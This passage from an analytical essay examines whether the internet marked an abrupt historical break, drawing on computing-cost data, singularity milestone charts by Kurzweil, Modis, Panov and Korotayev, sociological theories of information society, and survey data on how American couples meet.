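A change in measurement is unlikely to explain the break. Nordhaus rated machines up to about 1944 mainly by how fast they could add, and later ones by broader tests, so the measure changed at about the same time as the trend. But he found that addition speed alone grew at nearly the same pace as the full index between 1900 and 1978.

In a later paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), Nordhaus wrote that the cost of computing fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. A fall that fast would have made computing about a trillion trillion times cheaper, but the paper's chart shows it becoming tens of trillions of times cheaper. The 53% fits the chart only if it is the yearly growth in computation per dollar, in which case cost fell by about 35% a year and halved about every 20 months.

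None of this supports a break when the internet began. The first ARPANET message was sent in 1969, in a decade when the cost of computing fell more slowly than in the previous two. The web opened to the public in 1991, during the decade when the cost fell fastest, but Nordhaus's figures show the acceleration starting in 1985. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, puts a sharp acceleration in the fall of chip prices later, in 1994 and 1995, when manufacturers began to release a new generation every two years instead of every three. Even that acceleration is open to some doubt, because a study by Byrne and colleagues, cited by Coyle and Hampton, counted transistors and found a weaker boom in the 1990s than official price indices suggest.

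The most recent change is a slowdown. Until about 2004, manufacturers could double the number of transistors on a chip without making it use more power. After that, heat kept them from raising clock speeds much further, so they added more processing cores instead. Coyle and Hampton measured the cost of processors, not whole computers, so their figures can't be joined directly to Nordhaus's. They also chose 2005 and 2015 as the dividing years rather than estimating them from the data. The slowdown was smaller for graphics processors, which were designed to draw images and now do much of the computing for AI, than for ordinary processors. The cost of computing on graphics processors fell about 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and about 17% a year from 2015 to 2022.

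### The world's information capacity

Cheaper machines matter more when people buy more of them, so another approach is to add up the capacity of all the equipment in the world. Hilbert and López (2011) did this for 60 technologies between 1986 and 2007, from books and vinyl records to mobile phones. Capacity per head doubled every 14 months for computers built into other devices, every 18 months for general-purpose computers, every 34 months for telecommunications and every 40 months for storage. Hilbert also gives yearly growth rates of 58% for general-purpose computing, 28% for telecommunications and 23% for storage.

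These averages describe fast growth, but they can't reveal a break within the period. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) is more informative because it gives revised totals for four separate years. The world's computers could carry out 730 trillion instructions a second in 1986, 22.5 quadrillion in 1993, 1.8 quintillion in 2000 and 196 quintillion in 2007. The doubling time therefore shortened from about 17 months to 13 and then to 12. That is a moderate change in growth rate, and it happened as graphics processors overtook the simple control chips in cars and appliances as the main source of computing power. General-purpose computers provided 41% of the total in 1986 and only 3% in 2007.

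The same work also records a change in kind, from analogue to digital information. Digital technology has dominated telecommunications since 1990. In storage, it overtook paper, film, tape and other analogue media in 2002, according to USC Annenberg's *Ph.D. student calculates how much information is in the world*, and held 94% of all stored information by 2007. Broadcasting was only 25% digital that year. The quick switch in storage made far more of the world's information available for computers to search, copy and process. But the growth of total storage capacity, about 23% a year, would not by itself have revealed this change in format.

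TeleGeography's more recent *Connecting the AI Revolution* forecasts that the international capacity used by large content and cloud companies will grow ninefold between 2025 and 2035. That is a doubling every 38 months, slightly slower than the growth Hilbert and López found in telecommunications per head before 2007. The two measures cover different things, but neither suggests a jump.

### Quantity, window and scale

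The answer depends on which quantity is measured, even for the same years. Television carried more than nine-tenths of the information that communication technology delivered between 1986 and 2007, and broadcasting grew by only 6% or 7% a year, about as fast as the world economy. The internet is therefore hardly noticeable in a measure of all the information people received, although two-way communication grew rapidly. Hilbert and López write in the second part of their 2012 article that the choice of method depends on the researcher's question.

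Two tests of the same processors can also show opposite cost trends. In Coyle and Hampton's figures, the cost of running many whole-number calculations side by side fell by about 11% a year between 2015 and 2022, while the cost of finishing a single task quickly, in calculations with decimals, rose by about 15% a year. They suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have raised the price of machines that were good at such work.

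A break is visible only if the record includes enough of the trend before it. Hilbert and López's data begin in 1986, four decades after the largest break in Nordhaus's series, so they cannot show it. Whether growth looks like a break also depends on the interval between readings. When the time for computing costs to halve dropped from 39 months to 11 in the mid-1980s, a reading taken one year later would have been only about two and a half years ahead of the old trend, while one taken after five years would have been about 12 years ahead and would have counted as a substantial jump.

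The scale of a graph can create or hide an apparent break. The "knee" that Kurzweil saw in exponential growth disappears on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. On that scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

The curve a researcher fits to past data matters as much as the scale. AI Impacts found this when it studied the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Shipbuilders took about forty years to build a larger ship.

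## The internet on charts of accelerating history

Some writers have tried to compare the internet with farming and the steam engine, which can't be done with figures for chips and cables. They list the major milestones since the Big Bang and measure the time between them. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. If they keep shrinking in the same proportion, infinitely many milestones will occur before a finite date, and that date is the singularity. The internet usually comes at or near the end of the list.

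The best-known chart of accelerating history is "Countdown to Singularity", in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

### From a list of events to a date

Kurzweil based one version of the chart on a list that Theodore Modis published in 2002. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reprints the list and explains the method, which has five steps:

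1. Choose the events. Modis took lists from 13 sources and merged neighbouring events into 28 "canonical" milestones. The first is the Big Bang, and the last is the internet together with the sequencing of the human genome.
2. Date them. Counting back from 2000, Modis puts the industrial revolution at 223 years ago, modern physics and electricity at 100, the transistor and the structure of DNA at 50, and the internet at five.
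3. Measure the gaps. The last three are 123, 50 and 45 years.
4. Fit a curve to the gaps, or to the number of milestones per year.
5. Extend the curve beyond the last event.

Modis assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. The added complexity is therefore inversely proportional to that time, so it measures only how soon the next milestone came.

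### An exponential or an S-curve

Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to these values, using each milestone's number in place of its date. The two curves are nearly identical until milestone 23, the fall of Rome, and separate clearly only at the end. On the exponential, each gap is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before, so the internet should have arrived about 29 years after the 1950 milestone. It took 45 years, and Modis interprets the delay as the beginning of a slowdown.

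His choice of the S-curve therefore rests heavily on one gap, whose length depends on how one dates the internet. If the internet is dated to the first ARPANET message in 1969, the gap is only 19 years, which is shorter than the exponential curve implies.

Modis also has a physical argument for expecting the world's complexity to rise and then fall. When someone stirs cream into coffee, disorder rises throughout, but complexity rises and then falls. The cup is easy to describe at the start, when the cream floats on top, and at the end, when the two have mixed evenly, but hard to describe in between, when it is full of swirls. The coffee cup is a closed system, however, and Modis himself calls the world of his milestones an open one. Energy from the sun keeps reaching the earth, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a peak at any particular time.

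The two curves lead to very different forecasts:

| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

In the S-curve's forecast, the gaps between milestones lengthen again from 38 years to 245, roughly the past in reverse. The exponential's gaps shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total. Extending it past the five milestones in the table would put infinitely many more in about the same year, 2021.

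Modis checked the forecasts for a talk in September 2021 and found that none of the five milestones the exponential predicted had happened. He wrote that there had been many smaller advances, but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He was the only judge this time, whereas the original list drew on 13 sources, and a defender of the exponential might have nominated the smartphone. But the exponential has failed, because even a generous judge would have trouble finding five events on that scale, three of them between 2018 and 2021. The S-curve has not yet faced a comparable test, since its first milestone isn't due until 2033.

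A defender of acceleration could now cite developments in AI. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 AI agents were writing software and proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. If all this counts as one milestone, dated to 2022, it came 27 years after the internet, about halfway between the 14 years implied by the exponential and the 38 implied by the S-curve. That would be the shortest gap on the list, apart from those the exponential wrongly predicted, and would count against Modis's view that change has already peaked. If the chatbots and the theorem-proving agents count as two milestones, the latest gap is only four years and the acceleration looks dramatic. Modis would probably count one, since he merges neighbouring events and suggests that advances in AI, robotics and other fields could together make up the milestone of 2033.

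### Curves with a critical date

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list without knowing of Modis's. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, names 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to an "information revolution" in 1950, when most people in industrial countries came to work with information or in services. He fitted their dates with the formula

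tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where tₙ is the date of revolution number n, T is the length of the whole period, α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the last, and t* is the critical date at which the phases shrink to nothing. The best fit gave α = 2.67 and t* = 2004, with a margin of 15 years either way.

Panov's critical date of 2004 is the most direct numerical support for placing a singularity in the internet age. Its margin of error runs from 1989, when Berners-Lee proposed the web, to 2019, when half of humanity was online. Counting from the revolution of 1950, his formula puts the next ones in about 1984, 1996 and 2001, and all the rest before the end of 2004, so it gives no predictions for the years since. Panov concluded that people live near the end of a cycle that has lasted four billion years. He also warned that the pattern had no theory behind it and could not support serious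 predictions about the far future.

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, fitted the number of milestones per year instead. For Modis's list without the Big Bang, as Kurzweil used it, Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, obtained

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the date. This is a hyperbola, although Kurzweil calls the trend exponential. Whenever the rate y doubles, the speed at which it is rising quadruples. The formula implies these gaps between milestones:

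| Year | Gap between milestones |
|---|---|
| 29 | 974 years |
| 1829 | 97 years |
| 1929 | 49 years |
| 1979 | 24 years |
| 2009 | 10 years |
| 2019 | 5 years |
| 2026 | 18 months |
| 2028 | 6 months |
| 2029 | no value |
| 2039 | −5 years |

A negative gap has no meaning, so something else must happen by 2029. Korotayev expects development to slow down, and thinks the slowdown began decades ago. He compares this to world population, which followed the same kind of curve for centuries. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Korotayev uses a rounded version of their formula, which gives about the right figure for 1970, 3.8 billion, but gives 8 billion for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion people. He dates the departure from the curve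 to the early 1970s, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts it around 1993.

He argues that the two curves are connected, because population and invention feed each other. Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin suggesting that in human history the population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 from one of Panov's revolutions to the next, and that the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. If the rate of milestones really depends on population, it should have stopped following its hyperbola when population did. The turning point would fall in the computing era, within a few years of the first ARPANET message, but it would mark the end of the acceleration.

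The critical date is unreliable. When Korotayev applied his method to Panov's list, he got 2027 instead of 2004. Moving the date by those 23 years changes its distance from the invention of farming by only about 0.2%, but changes its distance from 1950 by more than 40%. The date therefore depends almost entirely on a few recent events, whose importance is the hardest to judge.

### The choice of events

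Critics have long suspected that these lists are arbitrary. The World of Weird Things blog post *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) asks why Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer but omits spaceflight and the moon landings. Panov concedes that there is no exact method for selecting his revolutions.

Kurzweil had tried to answer this objection with another chart, which combined key events from 15 sources and again showed a roughly straight line. But that chart and Modis's list both take events from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan, so they are not independent checks.

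Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov selected, described and dated their events, and changed his mind only when he compared their lists. The lists had no source in common, and only one event has much the same name and date in both. Yet the formula for Panov's list, y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01, is almost the same as the one for Modis's, and each accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate.

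Such a close fit is less surprising than it sounds. A constant of about 2 in these formulas means that each event is roughly half as far from the critical date as the one before. Any list that spreads its events fairly evenly across billions, millions, thousands and hundreds of years will roughly fit this pattern. The rates also differ by a factor of hundreds of millions, so a curve can miss individual points by a factor of two and still account for nearly all the variation.

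Modis's reprinted list mistakenly swaps two entries, putting the invention of agriculture 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago. Korotayev noticed the error in an earlier version and, following Modis's original article, put agriculture at 11,000 years ago. The swap does not affect the fitted curve, because the calculation uses only the dates. The fit also does not test whether the internet ranks with agriculture in importance. Modis assumed from the start that it does, and he compiled his list around the height of the internet boom.

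### Better memories of recent events

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber cast doubt on his own chart of accelerating history. His paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* starts with the history of computing. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623. Charles Babbage planned a programmable computer about two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working computers followed about a century after that, and the web came half a century later, in 1990. If the gaps keep halving, the series ends between 2030 and 2040.

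Schmidhuber (2007) then found the same pattern in all of human history. Counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years, he placed the spread of modern humans from Africa at 512 lifetimes, the bow and arrow at 256, agriculture at 128, and so on. The first commercial computers come one lifetime before 2040, and the personal computer and the web come half a lifetime before it. He expected the next step around 2020, when many computers would have more raw computing power than a human brain.

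But he advised readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the singularity, so he might have noticed dates that suited him and ignored the rest. He also imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on the printing press of about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge around 1540.

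Schmidhuber suggested that such patterns may come from the way people remember. Suppose history books give equal space to the events of two to four lifetimes ago, four to eight lifetimes ago, and eight to sixteen lifetimes ago. A list taken from these books will have the same number of events in each period, though each period is twice as long as the one that followed it. The list will therefore show acceleration even if important events happened at a steady rate. Combining more books doesn't help because, as Schmidhuber says of Kurzweil's historians, all the authors are contemporaries and probably share the same bias.

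Kurzweil has other evidence that depends less on memory. One of his charts uses adoption records, rather than judgements about importance, to show how many years the telephone, television, the mobile phone and other communication technologies took to reach mass use. Those times became shorter, but this shows only that new technologies have spread faster, which is a much narrower claim than the claim that history is converging on a date.

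### A time axis that ends at "now"

The line on Kurzweil's original chart stops about 30 years before he published it. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to the month before his article and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

The writer Kevin Kelly explains the problem with Kurzweil's chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. The chart measures time backwards from the present, and a straight line like Kurzweil's means that the gap between an event and the next one is always about the same share of the first event's age. If the share is half, the gap is 500 years for an event 1,000 years ago, five years for an event ten years ago, and one week for an event two weeks ago. The gap therefore shrinks to zero at the present, whenever the chart is drawn. Kelly imagines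 Benjamin Franklin drawing it in 1800 and finding the singularity in that year.

Modis's own dates bear him out. The table gives each gap as a share of the event's age, first for someone looking back from 1800 and then for someone looking back from 2000:

| Milestone | Years to the next | Share of age in 1800 | Share of age in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 6,093 | 56% | 55% |
| Wheel and writing | 2,470 | 52% | 50% |
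| Greek democracy | 997 | 45% | 41% |
| Fall of Rome, the zero | 901 | 73% | 63% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 316 | 93% | 59% |
| Industrial revolution | 123 | – | 55% |
| Modern physics, electricity | 50 | – | 50% |
| Transistor, structure of DNA | 45 | – | 90% |

Most of the shares are close to half in both columns, so both observers would draw a fairly straight line and conclude that history was converging on their own time. The observer in 1800 would have been wrong. In 1800 the gap after the printing press looked too large for how recent it was, but by 2000 it looked ordinary.

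Kurzweil agrees that nobody should extend the line. He told Drum that a logarithmic axis of past time cannot run into the future, and that the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) repeated that his singularity involves no infinity and compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see.

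That reply saves his forecast by separating it from the chart, but the chart then gives no date for a singularity, past or future. Kelly's objection has less force against Panov and Korotayev, who estimate the critical date from the data instead of fixing the end of the axis at the present. However, their estimate depends on very few recent events.

Kurzweil also used the yearly doubling of the internet's nodes to explain how smooth growth can have sudden effects. When the network grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The same three doublings ten years later, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, changed the lives of many people. If he is right, the internet could have transformed society while growing at a steady rate, and a chart of growth rates would not show when this happened.

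Kelly is open to a change of that kind. He writes that people have "a visceral sense" of living through something like a singularity with computers and the web, though he thinks the word describes it badly. He expects such transitions to feel continuous to people living through them and to become visible only afterwards, as with the origin of language. When he reposted the essay years later, a reader objected that the important question is whether the rules people use to coordinate with each other change abruptly, which can happen while the underlying growth stays smooth. Kelly agreed and said he had been wrong to equate the two.

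## Whether computer networks changed society abruptly

Since the early 1970s, sociologists have debated whether computing is changing the rules for how people deal with one another. More recently, economists have measured what happened in places that got internet access before others did.

### The case for a new kind of society

The American sociologist Daniel Bell made the first influential case in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). He classified societies by the work most people do. In pre-industrial societies they farm, fish or mine, in industrial ones they make goods, and in post-industrial ones they provide services. Bell expected services to overtake manufacturing as the main source of jobs, professional and technical workers to become the leading occupational group, and governments to plan the use of new technology. He also expected computers to help people make decisions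 by simulating the results.

Bell thought the central change was that theoretical knowledge was becoming the main source of inventions and government policy, just as capital and labour had been the main resources of industry. Thomas Edison and other nineteenth-century inventors worked largely by trial and error and paid little attention to the science of their day, but the inventors of the transistor needed quantum physics before they could begin.

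Bell expected a post-industrial society to emerge gradually, over 30 to 50 years, and he limited this claim to changes in the economy, technology and occupations. He thought these changes would create new political and cultural problems, but he did not think the economy determined how people would respond to them.

Networks are an old form of organisation, but large ones used to be hard to coordinate, so armies, states and factories relied on hierarchies. In *The Rise of the Network Society* (1996), the Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells argued that digital communication removed this difficulty. A firm could split its work among suppliers on several continents and rearrange them for each project, and financial markets could operate as a single unit in real time. Power would depend on who belonged to the important networks, and places outside them would lose out even if they were physically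 close to places inside. Castells still called the result capitalism, but thought it had a new technical basis and social structure.

Neither account clearly separates the new society from the old one. In *After Industrial Society?* (1978), the sociologist Jonathan Gershuny pointed out that many service workers design, finance or transport manufactured goods, and that households often replace services with goods, for example by buying a washing machine instead of using a laundry. Telegraph cables already connected the world's markets before 1914, and the political economists Paul Hirst and Grahame Thompson argued in *Globalization in Question* (1996) that the world economy of that period was in some ways as open as that of the late twentieth century.

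### Five definitions of an information society

The British sociologist Frank Webster examined such claims in *Theories of the Information Society*, first published in 1995. He found that writers who announce an information society define it in five ways, each with its own difficulty:

| Definition | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | Computers and connections in use | No one can say how many are enough |
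| Economic | Information's share of national output | Someone must decide which activities count |
| Occupational | The share of workers who handle information | Nearly all jobs involve some information |
| Spatial | Networks that link distant places | Postal and telegraph networks did this earlier |
| Cultural | Media and symbols in daily life | Hardly anyone has tried to measure it |

The economist Fritz Machlup estimated that knowledge industries produced 29% of American output in 1958. Marc Porat, another economist, put the information sector at 46% in 1967. Most of the gap arises because Porat also counted information work inside other businesses, such as a car maker's planning department. Job counts also depend on what is classed as information work. Webster gives the example of a railway signalman, who has to know the tracks and timetables and keep in touch with stations and drivers.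 Statisticians usually count him as an industrial worker.

Webster's main objection is that more information does not by itself make a new kind of society, and better statistics would not answer it. A count of information workers puts the clerks of a central planning ministry in the same category as the programmers of a software company, though the two groups may live under very different systems of property and government.

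Nobody has explained why a society should change in kind when half its workers handle information or three-quarters of its people are online. A change in quantity can sometimes produce a change in kind, as when heated water boils, but physicists can explain why that happens at a particular temperature. Bell's claim about theory avoids this problem because it concerns the role of knowledge rather than its amount, and Webster took it more seriously than the five measures. However, the shift Bell described is hard to date, because German chemical firms were already hiring university scientists to invent dyes in the late nineteenth century.

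By the fourth edition, Webster was urging readers to give up the idea of an information society and instead study the "informatization" of long-established relationships. For example, an employer who tracks deliveries by satellite is still an employer, though the tracking may make a large difference to the drivers.

### Computers as part of an older change

James Beniger, an American sociologist, argued in *The Control Revolution* (1986) that the information society began in the nineteenth century. Steam power moved goods and people faster than anyone could keep track of them. In October 1841, two passenger trains on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on, killing two people. The company responded with fixed timetables, clear lines of authority and regular reports. Similar problems arose in factories, wholesale trade and marketing, and the solutions included the telegraph,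 standard time zones, modern bureaucracy, market research and punched-card machines. Beniger considered the computer the latest of these solutions.

His employment figures support his argument. By his count, information workers made up about 7% of the American labour force in 1880, 25% in 1930, 42% in 1960 and 47% in 1980. Most of the rise came before 1960, when the country had only a few thousand computers, and the share hardly changed in the 1970s, the first decade of ARPANET. These figures have the weakness that Webster found in all such counts, but they use a definition that ought to favour computing.

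Beniger's theory explains less about networks that nobody uses for control. A dispatcher tracking trains is exercising control, but two strangers chatting online are not, unless "control" covers all communication, in which case no new medium could count as a break with the past.

In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1984) attacked the belief that computers would bring equality and democracy. He called it "mythinformation", an "almost religious conviction" that widespread computing automatically makes the world better. He thought it depended on four assumptions: people lack information, information is knowledge, knowledge is power, and wider access to information spreads power more equally.

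Winner rejected each step. People do not mainly lack information, he argued. Building libraries would not end illiteracy, because people who cannot read gain little from them. Knowledge sometimes helps people to act, as when a citrus farmer hears that frost is coming, but people can also be well informed and still powerless. Democracy depends on the people's right to rule, which a supply of facts cannot create. He also found earlier versions of the same hope in J. A. Etzler, who in 1842 promised a paradise within ten years through machinery, and Joseph Hart, who in 1924 expected electric power to bring decentralisation and freedom.

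Winner expected computers to strengthen large companies, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armed forces, which were best placed to use them. He wrote that any computer revolution would probably be conservative. In a later version of the essay, quoted by The New Atlantis, he complained that enthusiasts used the word "revolution" only to suggest an upheaval that everyone should welcome.

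Winner's argument counts against the utopian forecasts, but it does not rule out an abrupt change. He agreed that computing alters relations of power and disputed only the direction of the change. A rapid concentration of power in a few companies would also be a break with the past.

### What happened where access came first

Economists can estimate some effects of the internet because it did not reach everyone at once. They use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed when some people gained access with how they changed over the same period for similar people who gained it later.

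In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied employment after undersea cables from Europe brought much faster connections to African coasts around 2010. The cables mainly helped people near the land cables that carried the traffic inland, so they compared places close to those land cables with places farther away, using three sets of surveys from 12 countries. After the fast connections arrived, employment in the nearby places rose relative to the more distant ones, by 6.9% and 13.2% in the two multi-country surveys and by 3.1% in South Africa. Workers with little schooling gained too, and the jobs did not seem to have moved from other areas.

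The economist David Roodman reanalysed the data in a comment published in 2024 and found that most of the results weakened or disappeared when he located the survey respondents in other reasonable ways or redrew the zone that counted as connected. Hjort and Poulsen had counted places within about 500 metres of a cable as connected, but most of the location data were less precise than that. The employment gains are therefore much less certain than they first appeared.

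In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya matched the spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for ordinary web use, to Gallup interviews with about 840,000 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Going from no coverage to full coverage lowered the share of people who trusted their national government by about six percentage points. The effect was absent where governments censored the internet and strongest where they censored only newspapers and television. In Europe, 3G also reduced votes for ruling parties and increased votes for populist ones.

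These results bear on Winner's third and fourth assumptions. Information changed political opinions on a large scale, particularly where it had been scarce. But a loss of trust in the government does not mean that citizens gained power over it.

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this staggered opening to study its effect on students, combining the opening dates for 775 colleges with about 430,000 responses to a student health survey. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimated was about 22% of the effect of losing a job. They found evidence that the main cause was unfavourable comparisons with other students. Facebook was then a website for fellow students and had no smartphone app, so the figure may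 not apply to later social media.

The most recent of these studies, *What Happens When Dating Goes Online* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026), concerns marriage. It compared American counties in two periods: 2002–2013, when people used dating websites on computers, and 2017–2023, when they used mobile apps. A county with many single people will have many dating-app users and few weddings whatever the apps do, so the economists predicted each county's use from use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. Use in one county encourages use in the counties around it because dating services become more useful when more people nearby join.

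A 1% rise in dating website use increased divorces by 0.50% and had no clear effect on marriages. A 1% rise in dating app use reduced marriages by 0.40% and divorces by 0.33%. Ershov and colleagues suggest that the websites' long questionnaires helped people find better matches, which gave some married people a reason to leave. The apps made searching much easier but gave less reliable information about each person, so more people searched and fewer matched. Exceptions included apps for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people, which increased marriages.

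The economists assume that neighbouring counties affect each other's marriages only through dating services, which they call a strong assumption. When they repeated the analysis with randomly chosen counties in place of neighbouring ones, the effects disappeared, as they should have.

### From an effect to a historical break

Suppose half the adults in each of two towns have jobs. A fast internet cable reaches the first town, and five years later 56% of its adults have jobs, compared with 54% in the second. An economist would attribute the first town's extra gain of two percentage points to the cable.

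The comparison cancels out the four points that both towns gained. Those points may come from a national boom unrelated to the cable. They may also come from the internet, if firms in the first town now buy more from the second or if the whole country is reorganising its business around the network. A historical break would appear largely in this shared gain, which the method is designed to remove. Ershov and colleagues, for example, subtract any change common to all counties in a given year.

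The same reasoning limits how far anyone can extend the estimates. The study compared counties within a country where everyone could already get the apps, and it did not compare that country with one that had never had them. If the 0.40% figure held at every scale, doubling app use would cut marriages by about a quarter, but the study does not show that the figure holds that widely.

Comparisons of this kind can therefore show that the internet changed jobs, opinions or marriages, but not that society departed from its earlier course. Showing that requires a record that begins well before the internet and covers the whole population. One of the few such records is of how couples meet.

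### How American couples meet

For *Disintermediating your friends*, Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019) used two national surveys, from 2009 and 2017, in which Americans wrote about how they met their partner. They sorted the stories by category and year of meeting, producing a record that goes back to 1940. The table covers heterosexual couples, and its columns add up to more than 100% because a story could fit several categories.

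| How the couple met | 1995 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 2% | 39% |
| Through friends | 33% | 20% |
| In a bar or restaurant | 19% | 27% |
| Through or as co-workers | 19% | 11% |
| Through family | 15% | 7% |
| At primary or secondary school | 10% | 5% |
| At college | 9% | 4% |
| Through or as neighbours | 8% | 3% |
| In church | 7% | 4% |

Meeting online overtook meeting through friends as a way for couples to meet around 2013. The increase after 2010 in couples meeting at bars and restaurants comes entirely from couples who found each other online and then went there for a first date. Among same-sex couples, who have fewer potential partners nearby, the share who met online had reached roughly 65% by 2009 and was about 65% for those who met in 2017.

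In the 2017 survey, 89.5% of the heterosexual couples who met online had been complete strangers, up from 81% in 2009. A third person had brought together only 3.7% of them, down from 11.2%. The sociologists had reason to expect a different result, because earlier research had found that Americans used the telephone mainly to call people they already knew, which strengthened existing relationships. If the internet had worked the same way, friends would have kept introducing couples, but through Facebook.

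The survey depends on memory, and people tend to forget the part that friends played long ago. That would make meeting through friends look rarer in the past than it was, so the true decline may be steeper than it appears. Couples who break up are also less likely to appear in a survey of current partners, which could skew the results. This is less of a concern because Rosenfeld and colleagues found that how a couple met made no difference to whether they stayed together.

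The figures after 2017 rest on much weaker evidence. *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017 (HCMST 2017)* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023) describes two later rounds of the survey, which questioned 2,107 of the original 3,510 people in 2020 and 1,722 in 2022. Few of them had found a new partner in the meantime. Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows* draws on these data for the widely repeated claim that more than half of couples who met in 2021 met online.

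*Are most couples meeting online now*, by the pseudonymous blogger nuancepill, looks at the number of couples behind each year's figure and compares the figures with other surveys. These include the American Perspectives Survey, a national poll taken in August 2022, and a Swiss survey analysed by the sociologist Gina Potarca. The last column gives the approximate 95% range based on sample size alone.

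| Survey | When couples met | Couples | Met online | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How Couples Meet | 2017 | 60 | 39% | 27–51% |
| American Perspectives | 2017–19 | 210 | 27% | 21–33% |
| Swiss survey | 2017–18 | 413 | 25% | 21–29% |
| American Perspectives | 2019–21 | 202 | 30% | 24–36% |
| How Couples Meet | 2020–21 | about 37 | about 62% | 46–78% |
| American Perspectives | 2021–22 | 112 | 26% | 18–34% |

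In the How Couples Meet data, the share also dropped to 23% or 24% in 2018 and 2019. The blogger concludes that the high figures for 2017 and 2020–21 are probably random error. That could explain 2017, because the ranges overlap, but it is less convincing for 2020–21, where the whole range is above the others.

The pandemic probably explains part of that gap. Rosenfeld (2025), in *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession*, found that the share of American adults who were single rose from 18.9% in 2017 to 24.3% in 2022, mainly because people had trouble starting new relationships. Suppose 30 of every 100 new couples meet online. If the pandemic halves the number who meet in person, the online share rises to 46% even though the number who meet online stays the same.

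The surveys also measure different things. "Online" in How Couples Meet includes social media, games and forums, while the American Perspectives Survey asked about dating sites and apps. According to Daily Citizen, Rosenfeld told The Atlantic that the share who meet on dating apps has stayed at 25–30% since 2017, which agrees well with the other polls. The blogger objects that people who met on social media should have chosen "other" in the American Perspectives Survey, but very few respondents did. Some who met that way may have picked online dating as the nearest answer.

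Dating sites and apps probably bring together between a quarter and a third of new American couples, and all online meetings probably account for somewhat more. The growth seems to have stopped around 2017. SSRS's *Online dating 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,012 adults, found that 37% had ever used a dating site or app and 6% were using one, compared with 39% and 7% in SSRS's *The public and online dating in 2025* (2025), a difference within the margin of error. Among adults under 30, the share who had ever used one fell from 65% to 51%. Connecticut Public's *Have dating apps lost their luster* (2026) reports that Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and OkCupid, and its competitor Bumble are both losing paying users.

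### One custom and a whole society

The shift to meeting partners online was fast and large, but only partly a departure from earlier trends. Meeting through family, in church and in the neighbourhood had been declining since the Second World War, as people married later and young adults became more independent of their parents. The internet continued that decline. The clearest discontinuity in the record is the decline of meeting through friends, which had been the most common way to meet for about sixty years. Rosenfeld and colleagues date the start of this decline to roughly 1995, when web browsers became popular.

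Young people do not seem to choose partners only from among strangers. The Survey Center on American Life's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Dating Statistics* (2026) reports that half of young women were friends with their partner before they became a couple, compared with 20% of older women. Being friends first is different from being introduced by a friend, however, and some of these friendships may have begun online.

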